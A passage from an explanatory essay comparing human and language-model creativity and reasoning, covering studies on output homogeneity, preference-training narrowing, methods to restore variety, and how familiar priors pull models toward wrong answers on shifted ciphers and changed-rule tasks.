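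A habit can also take hold within minutes, as Abraham Luchins reported in 1942 using arithmetic puzzles about water jars. In one puzzle, people had to measure out exactly 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people five problems in a row that this method solves, then one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long method works again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most of the people who had practised the long method used it anyway, while nearly everyone in a comparison group without the practice saw the short one. The next problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the long method fails and 28 − 3 is the answer. Many of the practised group couldn't solve it. Some participants had to write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which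 reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Karl Duncker found a similar effect with objects and called it *functional fixedness*. His participants had to fix candles to a door at eye level, using what lay on a table, including tacks and some small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. All seven people given empty boxes succeeded, but only three out of seven did when the boxes held the tacks and other materials, so that people saw them as containers. The groups were tiny, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 people in 1952 and got much the same result: 86% succeeded with empty boxes and 41% with full ones.

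So priors influence people too, even in problems whose answers are easy to understand. People also accept an invalid argument more readily if they agree with its conclusion. But some participants used the short method or the boxes, and a few of Ward's students drew very odd animals. A fair comparison has to include the full range of people and of model outputs, and measure separately how good single ideas are and how much many ideas differ from one another.

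### How good single ideas are

Most comparisons use one of two short tests. In the Alternate Uses Task, a person lists unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a program scores the average distance in meaning between them.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of models with 100,000 people on the ten-word test. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and raising its temperature to 1.5 took its mean score above those of 72% of the people. However, the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model tested, and the top tenth scored higher still. The newest models tested dated from June 2025, so later ones may have closed the gap.

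Other studies disagree about whether models are more creative than the average person. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses and found that models were no more creative than people on average, and that the best people were ahead. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed the literature up to June 2026 and reports that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by 0.5 to more than 2.5 standard deviations. It also found that the best people were ahead in large samples.

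Models also did well on a test that requires answers to be valid as well as unusual. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), models produced a valid analogy 53.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for people, and a factually correct association 59.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for people. People tended to use everyday objects and feelings, while models more often named people and places, which suggests that broad factual knowledge gave the models part of their lead.

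These scores may not measure creativity in a model. Words picked at random from a dictionary are usually unrelated, so a program that picks words this way can do well on the ten-word test. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* includes such a program as a baseline, along with another that exploits the scoring rule. Psychologists use the score because it correlates with other signs of creativity in people, but the same correlation may not hold for models. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models score higher on such tasks, with smaller gains as they grow, but this doesn't show whether the scores measure creativity.

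A score for the finished list also doesn't show how someone arrived at the answers. *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (Nath, Dayan and Stevenson, 2024) examines the order of the answers. The researchers collected uses for a brick and a paperclip from 220 students and from eight models, now old, at eleven temperatures. A program recorded a "jump" whenever an answer fell into a new category and also differed enough in meaning from the one before. Someone who suggests using a brick to break a window, break a lock and crack nuts is searching *persistently* in one area, while someone who goes from a doll's house to an exercise weight to a coaster is searching *flexibly*.

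Students did about equally well with flexible and persistent lists, while the models' flexible lists scored higher for originality than their persistent ones. Models and students made a similar number of jumps overall, but individual models leaned strongly to one style, and some switched styles between the brick and the paperclip. Temperature did not affect the number of jumps in these tasks. When naming animals, the models were overwhelmingly persistent, and two listed them alphabetically. The researchers scored originality but not usefulness, so an impractical idea, such as using a brick as a ribbon, would have scored well. Still, it seems that a model and a person can write equally original lists while searching quite differently.

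### How much many ideas differ

The word lists that gave GPT-4 its high average were very similar. According to Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 70% of them contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". More than 90% of the lists from the later GPT-4-turbo contained "ocean". The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%.

Different models also resemble one another. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave people and models the two tests above and a third, Forward Flow, in which each word has to be the next one that comes to mind (details are in their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*). They recruited 102 people online and, for the main comparison, used seven models from seven developers. They measured originality as the distance in meaning between an answer and the prompt, or between the words of a list. They measured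 variety as the average distance between the answers of two people or two models.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models and people score similarly on originality, but the models' answers are much less varied. Shared phrasing could make the models' answers look more alike than their ideas are, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the analysis with only one-word answers. The gap in variety shrank, to 0.708 for models against 0.850 for people, but didn't close. They also told the models to be as bold and original as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. This raised the models' variety to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Five models from the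 Llama family were about as varied as models from unrelated companies, so switching to a competitor's chatbot adds very little variety.

The comparison slightly favours people, because a hundred strangers have lived different lives, while the seven models learned from much the same text. One person answering the same question a hundred times might also repeat herself a good deal. But for practical purposes it is right to compare many people with a few models, because millions of users put their questions to a handful of models.

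Models' answers also seem to be growing more similar. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the alternate uses task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. They took one answer per model for each prompt, so they can't say how much the range of each model's own answers has changed.

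People who take ideas from a model pick up some of this sameness. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with the option of getting up to five opening ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by writers with this option 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories by unaided writers. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on the ten-word test. The assisted stories were also more similar to each other than the unaided ones were.

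Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested whether the extra variety in human answers is just bad ideas that models leave out. They took college admissions essays, alternate uses for objects, and solutions to a problem between friends or colleagues, and measured how far each human answer lay from the clusters formed by 120 answers from GPT-5-mini. If models leave out only bad ideas, the distant human answers should be worse than those closer to the clusters.

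They weren't worse on any of nine measures. Essays one standard deviation further from the AI answers were rated a third of a standard deviation more creative. The people who wrote them also had slightly higher test scores and college grades, though those links were weak. Solutions to the personal problem were more original and about equally good. For alternate uses of a brick, the result held against a pool of 66 models.

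Moon and colleagues also found that the usual scores mean something different for models. An automatic creativity scorer tended to give people's answers higher marks when few other answers resembled them. Among AI answers that link was close to zero, and for the alternate uses task it was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that models can score well by wording the same few ideas in varied ways. This is the best reason to keep part of Brandt's third claim: a model that grades its own ideas one by one may not detect that it keeps repeating the same one.

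### How preference training narrows output

The narrowing appears even in trivial choices. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. When asked to name a city, Gemma-3 gives one of the same four cities 75% of the time. People are also bad at choosing randomly, and pick 7 far too often when asked for a random digit, but they are not as bad as these models.

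A base model that matched its sources would give answers about as varied as theirs, so prediction alone doesn't explain why models' answers are narrower. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour typical text, a model that learns from their ratings will too.

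To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with typicality measured by the probability a base model gave each answer. The result held with two different base models.

The effect on training follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the reward for an answer y is

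reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log P_base(y)

where P_base is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Post-training of this kind raises the reward but charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible outcome of such training is

P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ × e^(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels and only the power γ is left. Any bias makes γ greater than one.

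Suppose a base model gives three equally funny jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3, and cubing the probabilities and rescaling gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The raters' mild preference for the familiar breaks the tie, even though they never said the first joke was funnier. The effect is the same as sampling whole jokes at a temperature of one third. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

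The weak point is matching answers by correctness, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. Some of what the calculation counts as bias could therefore be good judgement. Preference training also isn't the only cause of lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some families of models lose most of their variety earlier, when they are trained on example answers, and that some models are too varied for their task.

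Some of the alarming figures also need closer examination. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that after preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test made up of factual questions with popular wrong answers, drew answers that all meant the same thing. Giving consistent answers to a factual question, such as whether people use only ten per cent of their brains, is not a defect.

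### Getting the variety back

If post-training has only made the rarer answers less likely, a different request might get the model to produce them. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five jokes and the probability of each. A model that gives the most typical reply would answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but it would answer this request with a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread it learned in its first stage of training.

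The prompt made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and more capable models gained more. When asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, whereas a plain request kept returning California and Texas.

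In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues go further and add randomness from outside the model. They put a random noun before the request, as in "Related to FOOD", and start each sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word. Asked for topics in world history, a model that has to continue from "Pas" might write "Pasta and the silk road". They asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. Ordinary requests produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe or America, while requests with the random words produced 1,307 from all over the world.

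They also counted, over 100 open-ended prompts, how often five separate answers were all different in substance:

| Source of the five answers | Prompts with five distinct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ordinary requests | 15% |
| People | 82% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 85% |
| Random words inserted | 95% |

On this count, GPT-5.1 goes from far below people to slightly above them without further training, so its ordinary score can't be the most that next-token prediction allows. The answers stayed relevant, but the count doesn't show whether they were good. Luo and colleagues corrected the grammar of the output but deliberately left the facts alone, because a model asked to check facts tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. The method therefore supplies Campbell's variation, but someone still has to select the good answers.

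Raising the temperature is a cruder way to add chance than starting with a random noun, because it makes every word choice more random, including the words that hold the sentence together. A random noun at the start changes the subject and lets the model write normally about it. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* reports that in the published version of Wenger and Kenett's study, higher temperatures made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

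### Thinking in the background

These methods all run only when somebody asks a question. Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggests that many of people's insights come from thinking that nobody asked for. A pun, a forgotten name or, once in a lifetime, a brilliant idea comes to mind while a person is doing something else. Neuroscientists link this wandering thought to the *default-mode network*, a set of brain regions that become more active when a person isn't concentrating on a task. A language model does nothing between requests. Its weights are also fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from what it has just worked out. Branwen compares it to a person who can't form new memories.

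The essay proposes a "day-dreaming loop" that could supply what is missing:

1. Pick two stored facts or concepts at random.
2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model, as critic, score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the few good results, so that later rounds can combine them with everything else.

This background search looks for Mednick's remote associations using Campbell's method. A million stored facts make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless, and each result worth keeping adds another million pairs to search. Branwen guesses that the search might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, a cost he calls a "daydreaming tax". Few users would pay it for an occasional insight, but a company might, and could then train cheaper models on the results.

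The essay tries to explain why language models had not yet made a genuine breakthrough, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems. They did this by working on questions that people had set, so background search isn't necessary for every kind of discovery. It might still matter for finding connections that nobody would think to ask about. The loop also depends heavily on its critic. A critic that scores ideas one at a time could fill the store with variations on a few high-scoring ideas, as the findings of Moon and colleagues suggest. Fixed weights look like less of an obstacle, because a system can save its results in a file and read them later.

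Much of the argument about people rests on introspection, and Branwen admits to not knowing where in the brain such a search would happen. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies in 2009 and found that people solve more problems after setting them aside for a while. But breaks may help without any search going on in the mind. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people word problems like Mednick's along with misleading clues, and reported in 1991 that a break helped mainly those whom the clues had misled. The break gave them time to forget the wrong answer, much as Luchins's participants needed to forget the long method. If breaks work this way, a model that starts each attempt with no memory of its earlier wrong answers already has the same benefit.

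## How familiar patterns pull answers away from the correct one

Tasks with only one right answer show more clearly than open-ended tasks how strongly familiar text influences a model, because a conventional answer can be wrong rather than just dull. The best-known tests are in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it, and the "embers" are the habits that this training leaves behind.

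### How a prior can spoil a task with one right answer

McCoy and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the problem that developers train a language model to solve, which is to find a probable output for a given input:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the prior, P(output), is how likely the output is as a piece of text, and P(input | output) is how well the input fits that output. If a task has one right answer, the fit is zero for every wrong answer, so the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's probabilities are rarely exactly zero. If the fit for a wrong answer is even slightly above zero, a strong enough prior can make that answer more probable than the right one.

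Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, as in Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common online because puzzle forums use it to hide hints. To decode "punagrq", one goes back 13 places from each letter:

- p → c
- u → h
- n → a
- a → n
- g → t
- r → e
- q → d

The researchers put the word "chanted" into the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons" and encoded the whole sentence. GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

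An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that, in this sentence, "changed" is 1,000 times as likely as "chanted" before the model looks at the cipher text. Suppose also that the model reads the cipher fairly well, giving the letters "punagrq" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "chanted" and 0.02 if it is "changed", where the true values are 1 and 0. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for "changed", so the wrong word gets about 96% of the probability. If a more careful reading cut the 0.02 to 0.0001, the second product would fall to 0.1 and "chanted" would win with 90%, even with the same prior. The model could therefore correct the mistake by either weakening the prior or reading the input more accurately.

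This example has a small flaw because the cipher text happens to have a "g" where "changed" has one, so a model that failed to shift that letter would make the same mistake. But McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many sentences in which they had replaced one word with an unlikely one, and the models restored the likely word more often than they gave the right answer.

### What the tests found in GPT-4

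These results are now dated. The GPT-4 version tested is from June 2023, and in the main tests it was not specially prompted to work step by step. Decoding takes exactly the same steps whether the output is probable or improbable. The researchers used sentences from a news site as the probable outputs. To make improbable ones, they replaced some words with unlikely alternatives and then shuffled the result, which gave strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

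| Task | GPT-4, probable answer | GPT-4, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The probability of the input mattered much less. This fits the argument, because a model can often handle an unfamiliar input by generalising from similar ones, whereas the prior over outputs affects its answer whenever it is at all unsure.

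GPT-4 also did much better on common tasks than on rare ones. In a big sample of web text, the most frequent cipher shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. A person who can decode a shift of 13 with pencil and paper can decode a shift of 12 just as easily. GPT-4 was also fairly good at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at computing (7/5)x + 31, which is not a standard conversion.

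When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often produced a famous quotation. One message about a university professor became Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this too, because if every output seems to fit the input about equally well, the prior alone determines the output.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. When they asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose, but probable messages and common shifts were still easier. They also report informally that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs did much better. A program that subtracts 12 from each letter's position works equally well whether or not the message is sensible English.

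### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

On shift ciphers, o1 got 92% of the most probable messages right and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is also wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. Reasoning made o1 much better at the task without making it less sensitive to how probable the answer was. o1 also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

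Rare tasks were much less of a problem. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, although the second task took far more reasoning tokens. The researchers then made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", to test whether the tasks had become too easy to show a difference. On this harder version, o1 sorted clearly better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

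McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the remaining bias. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes its reasoning, or it may consider several lines of reasoning and select the one that leads to a plausible-looking answer. They could not tell which, because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 47% is a poor guide to what a current one would score. More recent evidence of the effect comes from a smaller model with public weights, so researchers can examine its internals.

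### Looking for the prior inside Llama 3

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, reproduced the effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model did well at counting the letters in a list when the answer was a multiple of ten, but got nearly all other lengths wrong. Two of the researchers, McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, had also worked on the original study.

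In one cipher problem, the model had to decode "jogjefm" with a shift of 1. It wrote out all seven letters correctly (i, n, f, i, d, e, l) but then answered "infield". The correct answer, "infidel", begins with the token "inf". The model instead chose the more common token "in" and completed the word with "field".

To find where such preferences come from, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens. Llama 3 processes text in 32 successive layers, and the logit lens estimates which tokens the model would favour if it stopped after a given layer. The procedure had three steps:

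1. They asked the model to guess the answer to a cipher question before showing it the cipher text. It had nothing else to go on, so its ranking of the candidate words revealed its prior.
2. They asked it the real questions, 10,000 of them, and used the logit lens to rank the same candidates at every layer.
3. They checked how closely each layer's ranking followed the prior.

Most layers followed the prior on either almost all questions or almost none. This suggests that the prior is at least partly separate from the information about the right answer. But a layer could reflect the prior without causing the mistakes, so the researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour. They added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned either the whole model or a single layer on a few thousand examples. None of the test answers had appeared in the fine-tuning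 examples.

| Llama 3 8B | Counting letters | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The best evidence that the model already had the ability is that the added instruction roughly quadrupled accuracy on counting and acronyms without explaining how to do either. The instruction hardly helped with ciphers, so the evidence there depends on fine-tuning, and a few thousand examples can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out one it already had.

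Zhang and colleagues answer this objection with two tasks in which the prior should hardly matter: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. Fine-tuning helped much less on these tasks, but multiplication is also harder to learn than reading off first letters, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The mistakes in counting are more persuasive. After fine-tuning, the model was no longer unusually good at multiples of ten and simply got worse as the lists grew longer, as one would expect if it were really counting.

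### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In the tests so far, the usual answer is wrong because the right one happens to be unusual. Changed-rule tasks create the conflict deliberately. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 of them, which they call counterfactual tasks. The tasks include:

- Two-digit addition in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10.
- A version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In the list 5, 8, 2, item 1 is then 5, whereas in ordinary Python it is 8.
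- Chess openings with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places.
- Guitar chords on an instrument with one or two strings tuned differently.

A model might fail such a task only because it overlooked or misunderstood the new condition, so the researchers added an easy check for each condition. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given number. A model that answers 20 when asked what comes after 18 has understood what base nine means.

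GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, describes similar evidence that models often do arithmetic with a collection of shortcuts instead of the method taught in school, and that they make the most errors in the middle digits of a result. Shortcuts learned from base-ten sums would help little in base nine.

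Small sums in other bases soon stopped being difficult for language models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all ten number-base puzzles on each of five attempts. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces reasoning from small models that shows one way to do such sums. To add 66 and 50 in base seven, a model can convert both to base ten (48 and 35), add them to get 83, and convert back to get 146. The habitual answer would be 116, which comes from adding the original numbers as if they were in base ten. Converting first lets the model use familiar base-ten addition without making that mistake, much as a person might.

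Redefining the symbols of a programming language makes the conflict much harder to avoid. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a test built around a small language resembling C. The model is given a program and a complete set of formal rules for what each symbol does, and has to work out the final value of every variable. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so that, for example, + subtracts, − adds and < means "greater than".

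Take a program that sets n to 1 and then adds 1 to n for as long as n < 5. Normally n ends up as 5. If < means "greater than", the program asks at the start whether 1 is greater than 5. It isn't, so the loop never runs and n stays at 1. (The exchange of + and − makes no difference here, because the program never gets as far as using them.)

In another version, the researchers replace the familiar symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that hardly ever appears in modern text. The model must still follow the rules in the prompt, but it has no old habit to overcome. Comparing the two versions therefore separates the difficulty of following new rules from the pull of the old ones. The results for short programs written by people, with the rules in one of two notations, were:

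| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to reason step by step | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Misreading the rules can't explain the low scores. Given a rule, nearly all the models could pick its description from five options, even when the meanings were exchanged.

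Llama's two rows show that extra reasoning doesn't always correct a bias. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its results with the usual meanings and with unfamiliar symbols, so it could follow rules it had just read. But it still got almost everything wrong with exchanged meanings, perhaps because the habit also affects the written steps. If a model writes "7 + 2 = 9" on its second line, it will carry the 9 through the rest of its reasoning, however careful that reasoning is.

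Models trained specifically to reason did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely affected on these short programs. The study's title is therefore too broad, even for the models it tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

In mathematics, solvers often have to notice for themselves that the usual method won't work. Sun, Hu and colleagues tested this with *OMEGA* (2025), a set of automatically generated problems covering three kinds of generalisation, based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 problems at a time, rewarding correct answers, and then tested it on problems that differed from those in a controlled way.

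*Exploratory* generalisation means using a known method on a harder problem of the same type. On one set of logic puzzles, training raised a model's accuracy from 30% to 91% at the difficulty levels used in training, and the model scored 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points at the trained levels but only 8 at harder ones. When the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the highest difficulty level stayed at 3%, even after the researchers added more difficult examples to the training.

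*Compositional* generalisation means combining two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, the model practised finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose a lot, such as from 13% to 69% on problems about rotated polygons. But accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than six percentage points.

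*Transformative* generalisation means giving up the practised method for a different one. In one case, the model practised solving equations by testing a short list of whole numbers and fractions that could be roots. Then it met an equation of this kind:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The only candidates on the list are 1, 2 and 4 and their negatives, and none of them works. The trick is to write x as t − 2/t. Most of the terms then cancel, and what remains is

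t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This is a quadratic equation in t⁵, with solutions t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4. Both give the same real root, the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, which is about 0.196.

After training, accuracy on such problems stayed low, often at 0%. It rose by ten points in one of the seven categories, but when the researchers read the model's solutions, they found that it was still using the old method, on variants easy enough for that method to solve.

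Sun and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and write that people, by contrast, combine their skills naturally, but they tested no people. Their model was also small, and they trained it on a very narrow set of problems, each with a single method that always worked. They also tested larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on increasingly difficult problems, and accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. But the transformative results come only from small models, so they don't show whether a large model with broad training would find the substitution.

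### How people compare

Many people accept this argument: all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. It is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Hardly anyone accepts an argument with exactly the same form: all dogs are animals, and some animals are cats, so some dogs are cats.

Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported how often people accepted arguments of each kind, after telling them to judge only whether the conclusion followed:

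| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns, so logic did have an effect. But they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it wrote "changed" for "chanted", giving a plausible answer that the input ruled out. Wu and colleagues included a version of this reasoning test for models among their 11 tasks, with premises they had rewritten to contradict common sense.

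People seem to resist familiar patterns better when they have time to reorganise what they have learned. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and models the same made-up ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". They then judged statements with the names reversed ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and statements about people further apart in the ranking. In half the rankings Einstein was above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and in the other half he was below him.

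| Overall accuracy in the test | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% |

After fine-tuning, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 67B had learned the original statements perfectly, but they did no better than guessing when the names were reversed. People did well on every kind of statement.

Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than the people, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The surprising ranking lowered people's accuracy nearly as much as the fine-tuned models', by 4.6 points compared with 5.8. Only the models' drop was statistically significant, but the comparison included just 54 people and many more runs of the models. The researchers also excluded people who didn't learn the original statements well enough, which removed 31% of those with the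 surprising ranking and 19% of the others. This difference could also be due to chance, but if it isn't, the exclusions hid part of the influence of expectations on people.

The researchers' account of how people succeeded is more convincing. About half of the participants said they had combined the separate statements into one ordered list while learning, without being told to. During the test, those who relied on such a list were faster than the rest and about ten points more accurate. When given the finished list in its prompt, Llama 3.1 made no mistakes. So the model could use the list but did not create one, even when a prompt containing all the statements asked it to reason first. The study didn't include models trained specifically to reason, which might well write down such a list without being asked.

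People and models also differ on questions that have no single right answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 everyday inferences. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100 for how likely it was, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each did so 30 times. For example, they rated how likely it was that the crops perished, or that the water became contaminated, given that a drought had occurred in the region.

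The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. In between, people gave graded answers, while the models rarely chose the middle of the scale. On all 210 inferences, people's answers varied more than Gemini 3's. In a sample of 30 inferences, asking the models to reason for longer produced no statistically significant change in their typical answers. The researchers also read 100 pieces of model reasoning, and 90 explicitly discussed other things that might have happened, so a failure to consider alternatives doesn't explain why the models rarely chose the middle.

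Part of the difference in variety comes from comparing many people with one model, as in the creativity tests, and pooling the models' answers brought them closer to people's. The models' avoidance of the middle is harder to dismiss, because a new group of people reproduced the original group's typical answers across the whole scale. The study shows that the models judge differently from people but can't show that they judge worse, because nobody knows the true probability that a drought contaminates the water.

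### Telling a bias from an inability

A reminder, more reasoning or rephrasing the question may help when a model can reach the right answer but familiar text outweighs it, though not when the model can't reach the answer at all. The "infidel" mistake was clearly a bias towards familiar text, and so were Llama 3's counting mistakes, at least those that a single added instruction removed.

In PLSemanticsBench, when short programs used symbols with exchanged meanings, the model QwQ 32B got 71% right with the rules in one formal notation and 7% with the rules in the other. With the usual meanings, it scored 98% in both. It could evidently work with exchanged symbols, but its success depended heavily on the notation.

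Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested computer-generated programs of around 800 lines, compared with about 20 for the ones written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings. The fall from 100% on the short programs to 69% happened because the model lost track of a long calculation, since the symbols kept their usual meanings. The next 20 points were lost when the symbols were unfamiliar, though some of that loss may also come from length, because the rare letters roughly double the number of tokens. Only the last 23 points measure the pull of the old meanings. If the exchanged version had been the only one tested, a reader could easily have blamed the old meanings for the whole loss.

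*OMEGA* contains both kinds of failure. In the categories where the small model scored 0% before and after training, it probably had no way to find the new method. In a category about the rank of a matrix, the untrained model already solved 70% of the problems that needed an unusual approach. Training it on the usual approach improved its score on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the unusual ones to about 40%. Practice on water jar problems affected Luchins's participants in much the same way.

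## Whether reinforcement learning and search go beyond the base model

The small model in *OMEGA* became worse at some unusual problems after training on the usual method. The training used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Developers now train nearly all reasoning models this way. This seems to undermine the confinement claim, because a correct answer earns the reward however rarely people have written anything like it. But a model can earn a reward only for an answer it produces, so many researchers think the training just makes the model give some of its existing answers more often, which they call *sharpening*.

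### Learning from a checker

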